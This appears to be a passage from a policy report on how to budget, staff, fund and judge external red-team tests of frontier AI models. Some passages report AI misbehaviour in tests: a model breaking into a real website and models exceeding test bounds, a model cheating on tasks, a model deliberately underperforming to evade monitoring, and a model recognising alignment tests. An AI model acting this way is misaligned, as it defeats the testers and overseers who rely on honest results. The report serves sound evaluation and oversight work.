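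At the other extreme, the developer could have every release tested for 20 business days, the EU code's example. With a release every two months, one team could do this, since six tests would take 120 of its roughly 250 working days a year. But each two-month cycle has only about 42 working days, so the developer would have to stop changing the model for nearly half of every cycle. The plan also leaves the team no time for writing reports, for an incident, or for older versions still on sale.

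Suppose instead that the budget is 80 team-days a year, where a team-day is one day's work by the whole outside team. The developer releases new flagship models in January and July, a version with a web browser in May, and a version with retuned filters in September. It also releases small updates in March and November, which pass the automated comparison. Some business customers still use the January version in July, when it reaches the six-month limit.

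| Use of the outside team | Team-days |
|---|---|
| Full tests of the January and July models, 20 days each | 40 |
| Targeted tests of the May browser and September filters, 8 days each | 16 |
| Spot checks of the March and November updates, 2 days each | 4 |
| Retest of the January version at six months | 5 |
| Reserve for incidents and new attacks | 15 |
| **Total** | **80** |

In each full test, the team spends the first five days on the model before the developer's staff can use it widely, and the other 15 on the launch candidate with its final safeguards. The spot checks are an exception to the strict rule because the developer has evidence that the change isn't material, and the team uses the two days to check that evidence. Automated attacks run on every version all year and don't count toward the 80 days.

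Under this schedule, the newest version will have had a full outside test during four months of the year, a targeted test during another four, and a spot check during the remaining four. Testing every release in full would take 140 days, including the same reserve and retest of the January version.

Saving those 60 days makes testers more likely to miss attacks. If a team makes 100 independent attempts a day, and a particular kind of attack works once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it succeed is about 78% in 15 days, 55% in eight and 18% in two. Skilled testers would do better because they learn as they go, and a two-day check is long enough to find something like the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which took UK AISI six hours. But a spot check that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail.

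The targeted tests can also miss problems. If the training that taught the May version to browse also weakened its refusals on biology, the outside team would probably miss it, because the team spends its eight days on the browser. The automated attacks might reveal the problem if they include the right kind of request. Nobody outside the company tests the internal versions of the four smaller releases, and the outside team tests a special-access version like Daybreak Blue only if it sets aside some of the 20 days to do so.

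The biggest omission is that different attacks may require different expertise. If the developer needs separate teams for cyber and biological attacks, it must either buy 160 team-days or give each team half the time. It could reasonably leave the biologists out of the September test of the retuned cyber filters, but not out of the test of a new flagship model.

The reserve of testing days will cover one moderate incident, or a new class of attack that affects two or three versions. If an incident in April uses it up, the developer must buy more days or postpone a release when another incident happens. The developer should write that rule down in January, because by April a product team will have a launch date it wants to keep.

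### Assessors who stay inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI began trying an alternative to periodic tests in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture that includes red-teaming. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic wants the evaluators to "watch models take shape in training" and follow decisions about their release, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

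In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access close to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. They can't see customer data or privileged legal exchanges, or normally model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

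OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The four will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will send six people for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

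In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects have fixed terms of weeks or months, so they resemble long periodic tests more than a permanent presence.

The main advantage of permanently embedding an assessor at the developer is that they can raise problems earlier. On 8 May, METR published its outside review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An embedded assessor could have raised the same points while staff were still making the decisions. They can also hear about a change to a filter when engineers propose it, without waiting for the developer to decide that the change is material and call in testers.

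Capacity is the obvious problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and could examine only a sample of Anthropic's work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), so placing six at each of five developers would take more than half of them.

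Embedded assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC. Either way, other staff may now be more careful about what they share.

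Most of the agreed work at OpenAI concerns how models behave in training and internal use, so it won't show how long a determined customer would need to jailbreak the finished product. Measuring that still requires an outside team to attack the product. Embedded assessors could improve that team's schedule by checking the list of versions and the developer's decisions about which changes are material. In the example with 80 team-days, they would also be well placed to decide when to use the reserve, since they would probably learn of an incident or a late change to the safeguards before the outside team.

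## Choosing testers for expertise and independence

Testing whether a model will answer forbidden questions about a virus takes skill at getting past its refusals and enough virology to judge whether its answers are right. One person may not have both, so a buyer (usually the developer) who asks for "qualified red-teamers" could end up with only one of the two. The buyer also needs testers who are independent enough to report bad news about a company that pays them or controls their access to its models.

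### Skills for each threat

For each of six kinds of threat, the table lists the knowledge testers need and the evidence a buyer can ask for. Clearance here means government permission to handle classified information.

| Threat | What testers must know | Evidence to ask for | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry misuse | Laboratory practice in the field, and which steps usually defeat a novice | Lab work or publications in that field; earlier gradings of model answers that a second expert checked | Only if the test uses classified weapons knowledge |
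| Cyber misuse | How to exploit software flaws, build tools around a model and contain a test | Credited discoveries or a practical exam; the containment plan from an earlier test | Only for classified methods or networks |
| Jailbreaks | How refusal training and filters work, and how to adapt attacks to them | Jailbreaks that a developer confirmed, with the hours spent; contest results | No |
| Attacks on agents | Prompt injection, permissions, and ordinary web and cloud security | Confirmed attacks on agents with working tools | Only for classified systems |
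| Deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour | Experiment design, and how to spot cheating or signs that a model recognises a test | Published evaluations with enough detail for others to check | Usually no |
| Harms in other languages and cultures | Fluent language, slang, local politics and law | Time spent living or working there; sample judgements compared with other speakers' | No |

Requiring security clearance for all testing would exclude many good testers because of their nationality or because clearance takes months. Testers who see dangerous answers or unreleased models still need background checks and secure computers, but a private firm can arrange both.

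In biology, a developer can separate subject expertise from jailbreaking skill. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request, so they didn't need to know any jailbreaks. They scored how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. If testers attack the publicly available version instead, they need jailbreaking skill, and someone with laboratory experience then has to review the output.

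Cyber testers also have to keep the model inside the test, which is harder than it used to be. OpenAI (2026) described failures at two of its outside testers last summer. The security firm Irregular meant to isolate its hacking exercises from the internet but misconfigured the environment. The name of a fictional target matched a real website, and the model broke into that site. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools, but it didn't tell the models exactly how they could use that access. It found 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test. Both teams are experienced, so a good record of finding flaws doesn't guarantee good containment.

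Much of the skill in testing for deceptive behaviour is checking whether the model earned its score. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Human reviewers found that it had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

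Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but testers can't rely on it. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Testers therefore also need experiments that compare a model's behaviour under different incentives. Apollo Research did this with GPT-5.5 by leading it to believe that a high score might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, though in 52% of those cases its reasoning showed signs that it recognised the situation as an alignment test. Deciding how reassuring that result is takes more judgement than running the test.

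Language testers need local knowledge as well as fluency, though this looks like the easiest expertise to find and buyers may be tempted to use translators. A fluent speaker from another country could easily miss that a harmless-looking phrase is a slur, or that a rumour about a polling station has led to violence before. Microsoft's finding that refusals in its Phi-3.5 models carried over from English to three other languages is encouraging, but it covers only requests the models already refused in English.

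### A standard for the team

Few people could fill every row of that table alone. Requiring every tester to be an expert in both virology and jailbreaking would exclude most virologists and most jailbreakers, including people who work very well together. UK AISI's test of OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards worked because the team as a whole had both skills.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses its testers. OpenAI starts with open questions about the model and the people who might misuse it, then looks for testers who can answer them. Its priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 were misleading pictures and bias. A single fixed list of qualifications would not have suited both models. OpenAI also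 considers testers' age, gender, education, location and languages, since people with similar backgrounds tend to test models in similar ways.

OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have already seen the early results. This is practical, but if they overlook a risk, they may also fail to recruit testers who understand it. For example, if nobody thinks to invite an election expert, a virologist on the team can't raise the concerns that expert would have raised. Ahmad and colleagues expect outside testers to broaden the initial list, which is more likely if the contract reserves some days for threats the testers choose themselves.

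OpenAI's practice has become more specialised since then. Its 2025 account distinguishes expert probing, which draws on knowledge of a field, from red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards. The company now hires specialist firms for jailbreak tests. Its 2026 playbook recommends testing resistance to expert misuse with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. UK AISI did something like this with GPT-5.5 by building software that automatically applied its universal jailbreak across many requests and long conversations, so a jailbreak team now needs a good programmer too.

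OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its methods when repeating the work would take too much computing power. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside assessors reviewed the approach over several weeks, and OpenAI changed parts of it as a result. Reviewers for this kind of work need to know how to train large models, but even a good review of a developer's test shouldn't count as external red-teaming.

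Specialist firms are a sensible choice for cyber and jailbreak work, but they may not cover the regions and languages discussed in the 2024 white paper.

If a standard applies only to the team as a whole, a firm can put a famous researcher on the proposal and give the work to somebody else. The contract should name the people who will do the work and the number of days each will spend on it. It should also require two people who can judge each kind of dangerous answer, because experts disagree and a second opinion matters more as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues warn that judging outputs will take more expertise over time, so a biologist who was qualified to assess GPT-4 may not be qualified to assess Astra.

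### What the available credentials cover

OffSec, the company behind the OSCP certificate, also offers the OSAI certificate for AI red-teamers, which has a practical exam in attacking AI applications and the systems around them. Hack The Box, a security training company, developed a hands-on AI red-teaming course with Google. Passing the exam or completing the course is reasonable evidence that somebody can attack a chatbot or an agent with access to company data. It is much weaker evidence that they can get past the several layers of filters protecting a frontier model, and it doesn't qualify them to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous. The established CREST exams are useful mainly for the ordinary network security part of the job.

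OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, from January 2025, gives advice on planning tests of the model, the application built on it, the supporting infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. OWASP has also published criteria for comparing red-teaming vendors and tools, which can help a buyer distinguish a firm that designs attacks for a particular system from one that replays a library of old jailbreaks. But OWASP doesn't examine or license the firms, so the buyer still has to check a vendor's claim to "follow OWASP".

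Two international standards can be mistaken for tester qualifications, but neither shows that someone is qualified to red-team an AI system. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for running AI responsibly. A body could be accredited without employing anyone who has ever jailbroken a model. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems, and one part is devoted to red-teaming. The series is meant to describe methods, so it could help a buyer specify the work but not identify who can do it well.

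The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions of an evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, with questions about conflicts of interest, that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, has already used it to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing Astra but SecureBio got only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, so a reader who knew only that it had tested Astra would think the test was more thorough than it was.

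No published study seems to show that people or firms who meet these schemes' requirements find more weaknesses in frontier models than those who don't, which is unsurprising because most of the schemes are new. A buyer should therefore use the schemes to draw up a list of candidates and choose among them in some other way.

### Testing the testers

Alternatively, a developer can test candidates by asking them to break a model. It can keep an old version with weaknesses it has found and never published, and give each team the same access and the same number of hours. This resembles the trial suggested earlier for network testers, except that the buyer can run it before every large contract.

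The trial needs enough tasks to separate skill from luck. Suppose a strong team solves each task 70% of the time and a weak team 30% of the time, and that results on different tasks are independent. With three tasks and a pass mark of two, 78% of strong teams pass, but 22% of weak ones do too. With ten tasks and a pass mark of six, 85% of strong teams pass and only 5% of weak ones. Ten tasks might take a team several days. The developer should pay for that time, because otherwise small firms and non-profits won't take part.

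A trial gives an advantage to teams that know the developer's older models, and the developer could design tasks that favour a firm it likes. The trial also rewards known kinds of attack, but the most valuable tester may be the one who finds something nobody planted. Past discoveries that the developer or another independent team has confirmed are better evidence of that ability. The buyer should ask how many hours and people each discovery took, because a contest winner who found one jailbreak in 300 hours has shown a different ability from a team that finds one in six hours.

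### Open entry

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from invited and public testers of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first exercise, a bug bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions.

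In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long challenge in which the public could try to jailbreak one of its AI systems. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and produced more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four of them got through all eight levels, one using a universal jailbreak and another using something close to one. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The two groups attacked different versions of the defence, and the number of questions also differed, so the results don't show that the public were better at breaking it than the invited testers. The version in the bounty was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests, which presumably also made it harder to break.

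The public challenge is still a good argument for open entry. Only four of the 339 participants, about 1%, passed every level. If Anthropic had hired ten of the 339 at random, it would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of those four. A better selection method would improve the odds, but nobody has shown that selecting by certificates or CVs would have identified them. The agent contest and the one run by Nasr and colleagues also support open entry, because the crowds succeeded in both.

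There are serious arguments against relying on the public. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a new jailbreak can help criminals before the developer fixes it, and that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Repeated exposure to violent or abusive material can also harm the testers, and a contest organiser can't easily support hundreds of strangers. Public entrants also can't see unreleased models, internal systems or the developer's own policies.

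OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty took a middle course by screening its entrants. Another option is to let anyone attack a filter for a harmless stand-in topic, such as an invented chemical, and reserve real weapons questions for vetted testers. Winners could then apply to join the vetted group. The stand-in filter might be weaker or stronger than the real one, so this option would work better for finding talented people than for measuring the safeguards.

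### Who pays

METR and Apollo Research take opposite approaches to payment. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should generally receive a fair market price for their work. Apollo doesn't accept fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also excludes staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

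METR's approach removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but others remain. It uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies and needs their permission to study unreleased models. NPR quotes METR's admission that such benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". CNBC reports that donors committed around $71 million to METR in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Most testers couldn't raise anything like that, so a rule against payment would leave the work to governments and a few admired charities.

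Apollo's approach could support many more organisations, but it doesn't settle what happens to a tester that publishes something embarrassing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this problem with CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. But even when the fee for one assessment doesn't depend on its results, the tester may still need the developer's goodwill to get the next contract.

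The question of independence is more acute in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Anthropic pays directly for the work of the Accenture staff who will assess it. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate partnership to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that the companies' announcements of the safety work didn't address the possible conflict. Accenture could keep the two teams apart, as large auditing firms do, but an unfavourable safety report would still make the partnership awkward. Anthropic has said that, in the long term, money for independent evaluation should come from pooled or government sources.

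*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. At the spending levels used in the paper, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per developer. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. The paper compares the present system with Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

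This proposal matters mainly because the developer would no longer choose its tester. If companies filled a common fund but each still picked its own tester, testers would have nearly the same reason to please them. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start the fund, so developers might influence its rules even if a non-profit ran it. A single committee could also favour a few familiar assessors. The fund still seems better than direct payment for the most important tests, but a buyer who needs testers next month can't wait for it.

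### Control over people and publication

Independence also depends on what testers can publish. OpenAI's standard contract terms from 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from their work. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is legitimate, but a general right of approval could also let it block findings that are accurate and harmless to disclose but embarrassing.

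The terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors are better in this respect. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

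The same programme limits whom the assessors can meet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which of its staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) supports the point about staff. It reports that if employees outside the approved group contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

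A developer should be able to reject a tester for failing a security check but not for past criticism. It should therefore give its reasons for any rejection in writing, and the testing firm should be free to report how often its testers were rejected.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the dispute is partly about how they dealt with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

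Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. In Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang said the message to other staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

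OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, carried at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific about the reasons.

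The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding details about former employees, and an employee can criticize the company sincerely and still be careless with secrets.

Whichever account is true, a contract can help other staff know what they can safely tell testers. The developer can list the subjects employees may discuss with testers and promise in writing not to punish anyone for honest answers about them. If the developer suspects a leak, someone both sides trust can examine the records. These terms wouldn't, and shouldn't, protect someone who hands over source code without permission.

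### People who change sides and contracts that repeat

Experts in this field tend to know each other. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI developers, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Barring everyone with a friend at a frontier developer would exclude many of the best testers.

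Money and recent responsibility are better grounds for exclusion. Koivula and Tlaie point out that testers who used to work for a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell. Such people shouldn't test that company's systems. For people who recently built the safeguards being tested, California's twelve-month rule is a reasonable model. Testers who hope to work for the developer also need attention, because they have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which is a start on addressing this problem.

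A returning team already knows the safeguards, so it spends less of a short test learning them. UK AISI's several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 probably benefited from this. But the team may also repeat its favourite methods, which the developer learns to defend against. Koivula and Tlaie want testers to rotate after a set period, but replacing everyone at every update would be wasteful for a model that changes several times a year. Keeping one team and adding a new one at least once a year would retain the knowledge and still provide some fresh attacks.

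### The shortage of testers

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. That might be enough if demand were spread evenly. If five developers each bought 80 team-days a year for each of four risk areas, as in the earlier example, they would need 1,600 team-days, or about eight teams working 200 days each. But if three of them launched models in the same month, those three would need 12 teams at once, and many teams would have little to do in other months.

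Strict rules on expertise and independence can sharply reduce the supply of testers. Suppose ten organisations can test biological safeguards, but half have a conflict of interest with a particular developer. Requiring five years' experience might exclude another three, leaving the developer with a choice of two. Its competitors would probably be using the same two, so any attack that neither thought of would go untested across the industry.

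One argument for letting only a few firms qualify as testers is that, if the law required outside tests, those firms could insist on enough time and access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies now "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. But the few qualified firms could also raise their prices and resist new competitors, as privileged professions often have. A legal duty to test, with entry rules that newcomers can meet, would give testers much of the same bargaining power without closing the profession.

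Money alone won't fix the shortage of testers soon. Two METR staff members and another outside researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. AI will probably take over more of this work as it improves. For now, the quickest way to train more testers may be to pair experienced ones with newcomers who have done well in contests or have specialist knowledge, and count the joint work towards the newcomers' record.

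### A sample requirement

The thresholds below are judgements, since nobody has measured which ones produce the best tests. A buyer could change them but should be able to explain why.

- For each threat in scope, the team must include at least two people who can judge whether an answer or action is dangerous. At least two members must have broken a comparable model's safeguards in the past 24 months, with confirmation from the developer or another independent team.
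- The contract must name the people who will do the work and the days each will spend on it. Newcomers can do up to a third of the work under supervision.
- Candidates can prove their skill through confirmed discoveries or a paid trial of at least ten tasks. A certificate can support an application, but no particular certificate is compulsory.
- Cyber testers must submit a containment plan, and a person who didn't write it must check it before the test begins.
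- No tester may hold a financial interest in the developer, or have worked on the systems under test in the past 12 months. Testers must disclose close personal relationships and any job discussions with the developer.
- The fee can't depend on the result. The testing firm must disclose fees, free computing credits and other business with the developer. If the developer provides more than 25% of the firm's income, a second firm without that dependence must test the same threats.
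- At least one team each year must be new to the developer.
- The developer can remove confidential or dangerous details from the published report, but not findings because they are unfavourable. The testers can state what kind of material is missing and how it affects their conclusions.
- The developer must not punish employees for honest answers on the agreed subjects. Testers and employees must have an outside contact to whom they can report interference.
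- If the developer can't find a team that meets these conditions, it must publish the condition it relaxed, the organisations it approached if they agree, and the time and money it offered them.

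## Judging whether a completed test was adequate

Even a skilled, independent team can produce a weak test, because the developer usually controls what the team attacks and for how long. Readers need to work out which problems a test could have found before looking at its results.

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that an outside team tried 300 times to get past a model's biological safeguards and never succeeded. That could be good evidence that the safeguards are effective or almost no evidence, depending on how the team tested them.

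### Which version the team attacked

The test report should identify the exact model and safeguards tested, not just the product name, so that readers can compare them with what is on sale. If the developer retuned its filters after the test but didn't change the model, any measurement of what the model knows with the filters off still holds, but failed attempts to get past the old filters are weak evidence about the new ones. If the developer retrained the model, both kinds of result need checking again.

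### What the testers could see

"Pre-release access" can mean anything from using a chat window to inspecting a model's internal activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements into three access levels (AL). The paper focuses on capability tests, but the distinctions also matter for attacks on safeguards.

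| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it with the filters on or off; use a version without refusal training; read its reasoning | System prompt, tools, design of the safeguards, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, see the probabilities behind its word choices, and see the filters' verdicts | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
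| AL3 | Also read and change its internal activations, and test the filters separately | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 gives testers far more access than a customer gets. With only the public product, a refusal can hide what the model knows, and usage limits can prevent testers from making enough attempts for a reliable measurement. If testers can see the filters' verdicts, they can tell which layer blocked an attack and concentrate on it. With access to the model's internals, they may find a backdoor that they would never trigger by typing prompts.

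If the team that made the 300 attempts could see the filters' verdicts, its failure is more reassuring than failure by a team that saw only refusals. A success with that access is less worrying, since an ordinary attacker might not manage it without the extra help.

Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to standards in the EU code of practice, with AL1 as the minimum, though this is their own interpretation of the code. They think developers could offer AL2 now, through controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements. AL3 carries a greater risk that somebody will copy valuable details of the model, so a developer that refuses it isn't necessarily hiding a problem. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3, the deepest level, on a closed model.

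### How long they had

How long testers had is easier to check than how much access they had, and the documented periods vary widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's later study of how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up used about 11 weeks of company data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Pre-launch tests have often been much shorter.

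| Work | When | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 1 week |
| Apollo Research and UK AISI tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | A week or less |
| METR's assessment of four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 4 weeks |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 4 business days |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | 29 July to 16 August 2026 | 6 days on site |
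| METR's study of AI development at Anthropic | Mid-August to late October 2026 | About 11 weeks |

The two longest projects in the table examined companies rather than one model about to launch, so the work of the private firms that spent more than a month on GPT-5.6 is a better precedent for a pre-launch test.

Charnock and colleagues expect that testers given one to three weeks will find mostly obvious weaknesses. In that time, testers can use familiar prompts and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or rerun tests that went wrong. Deeper access can save some time, though testers also need time to learn how to use it.

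The reader should also ask how many people did the work. If two people made the 300 attempts by hand in four days, each made about 38 a day, which leaves little time to study a refusal and invent a better attack. If a script made them in an hour, the team may have spent the rest of the four days preparing it, or may have done very little.

### What the test left out

A scope statement should list what the team didn't test and why. The biological test in the example might have covered only single conversations in English text, leaving out images, other languages and agents that search the web. Those limits could be sensible on a small budget, but a customer who plans to connect the model to a laboratory's files would learn little about the risks of doing so.

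System cards can also mention outside experts who only reviewed methods or tested the model's knowledge, so a reader who counts the outside organisations may overestimate how many tried to break the safeguards.

The developer may also have changed the scope during the test. If agents were originally in scope and the team dropped them because the tools didn't work, the report should include that. Otherwise, readers could mistake a technical failure for a decision that agents weren't important.

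### Who controlled what the testers published

If the contract lets a developer block unfavourable reports, the reports that reach the public will look good whatever the model is like, even when the testers are honest.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. One excerpt treats the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so testers may need permission even to explain the limits on what they can publish. Another defines a non-public model as any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If testers break an early snapshot and OpenAI releases only a better, retrained version, the testers would need written approval to publish the original failure. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful, since an attack on the snapshot might still work on the released version. But people who read the final results may not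 learn about the earlier failures.

A third, more generous excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on generally available versions without that approval. Most other confidentiality duties end after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for longer. Two years is still very long for this purpose, because hardly anyone will be using the tested model by then.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports and they may publicly dispute the redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and access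 close to an employee's. Two outside reviewers of Anthropic's work can therefore have very different rights.

METR begins its reports with a statement on whether the developer redacted anything important to the conclusions. Every report on an outside test should include one, although it doesn't let readers check the missing evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of the company's development speed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That may well be true, but outsiders still can't check METR's estimate.

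### Whether anyone retested the fixes

A developer may call a weakness fixed after an engineer has changed a filter and tried the original attack once. A better retest uses the final version, repeats the original attack many times and adds variations the developer hasn't seen. The testers who found the weakness should preferably do the retest, since they know which variations came close to working.

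The number of times testers need to repeat an attack after a fix depends on how often it worked before. If it worked 20% of the time, ten failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time even if the fix did nothing. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 failures in a row, or 149 if the attack worked only 2% of the time.

Passing a retest shows that the fix made a difference to one attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI completely blocked its best automated attack, but UK AISI found other universal jailbreaks in every round. A report should therefore separate the results of retesting known attacks from those of any new search for attacks.

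### What "no successful attack" means

Suppose the team behind the 300 attempts gets good answers to all these questions. Even then, the true success rate might not be zero. With a success rate of p per attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one at which a clean run would happen just 5% of the time:

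(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 300 of 300 attempts fail, the upper limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, all 300 would fail less than 5% of the time.

Even if only 1% of attempts succeeded, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300, by the formula for repeated attempts. The test doesn't show that the success rate is as high as 1%, but it can't rule that out.

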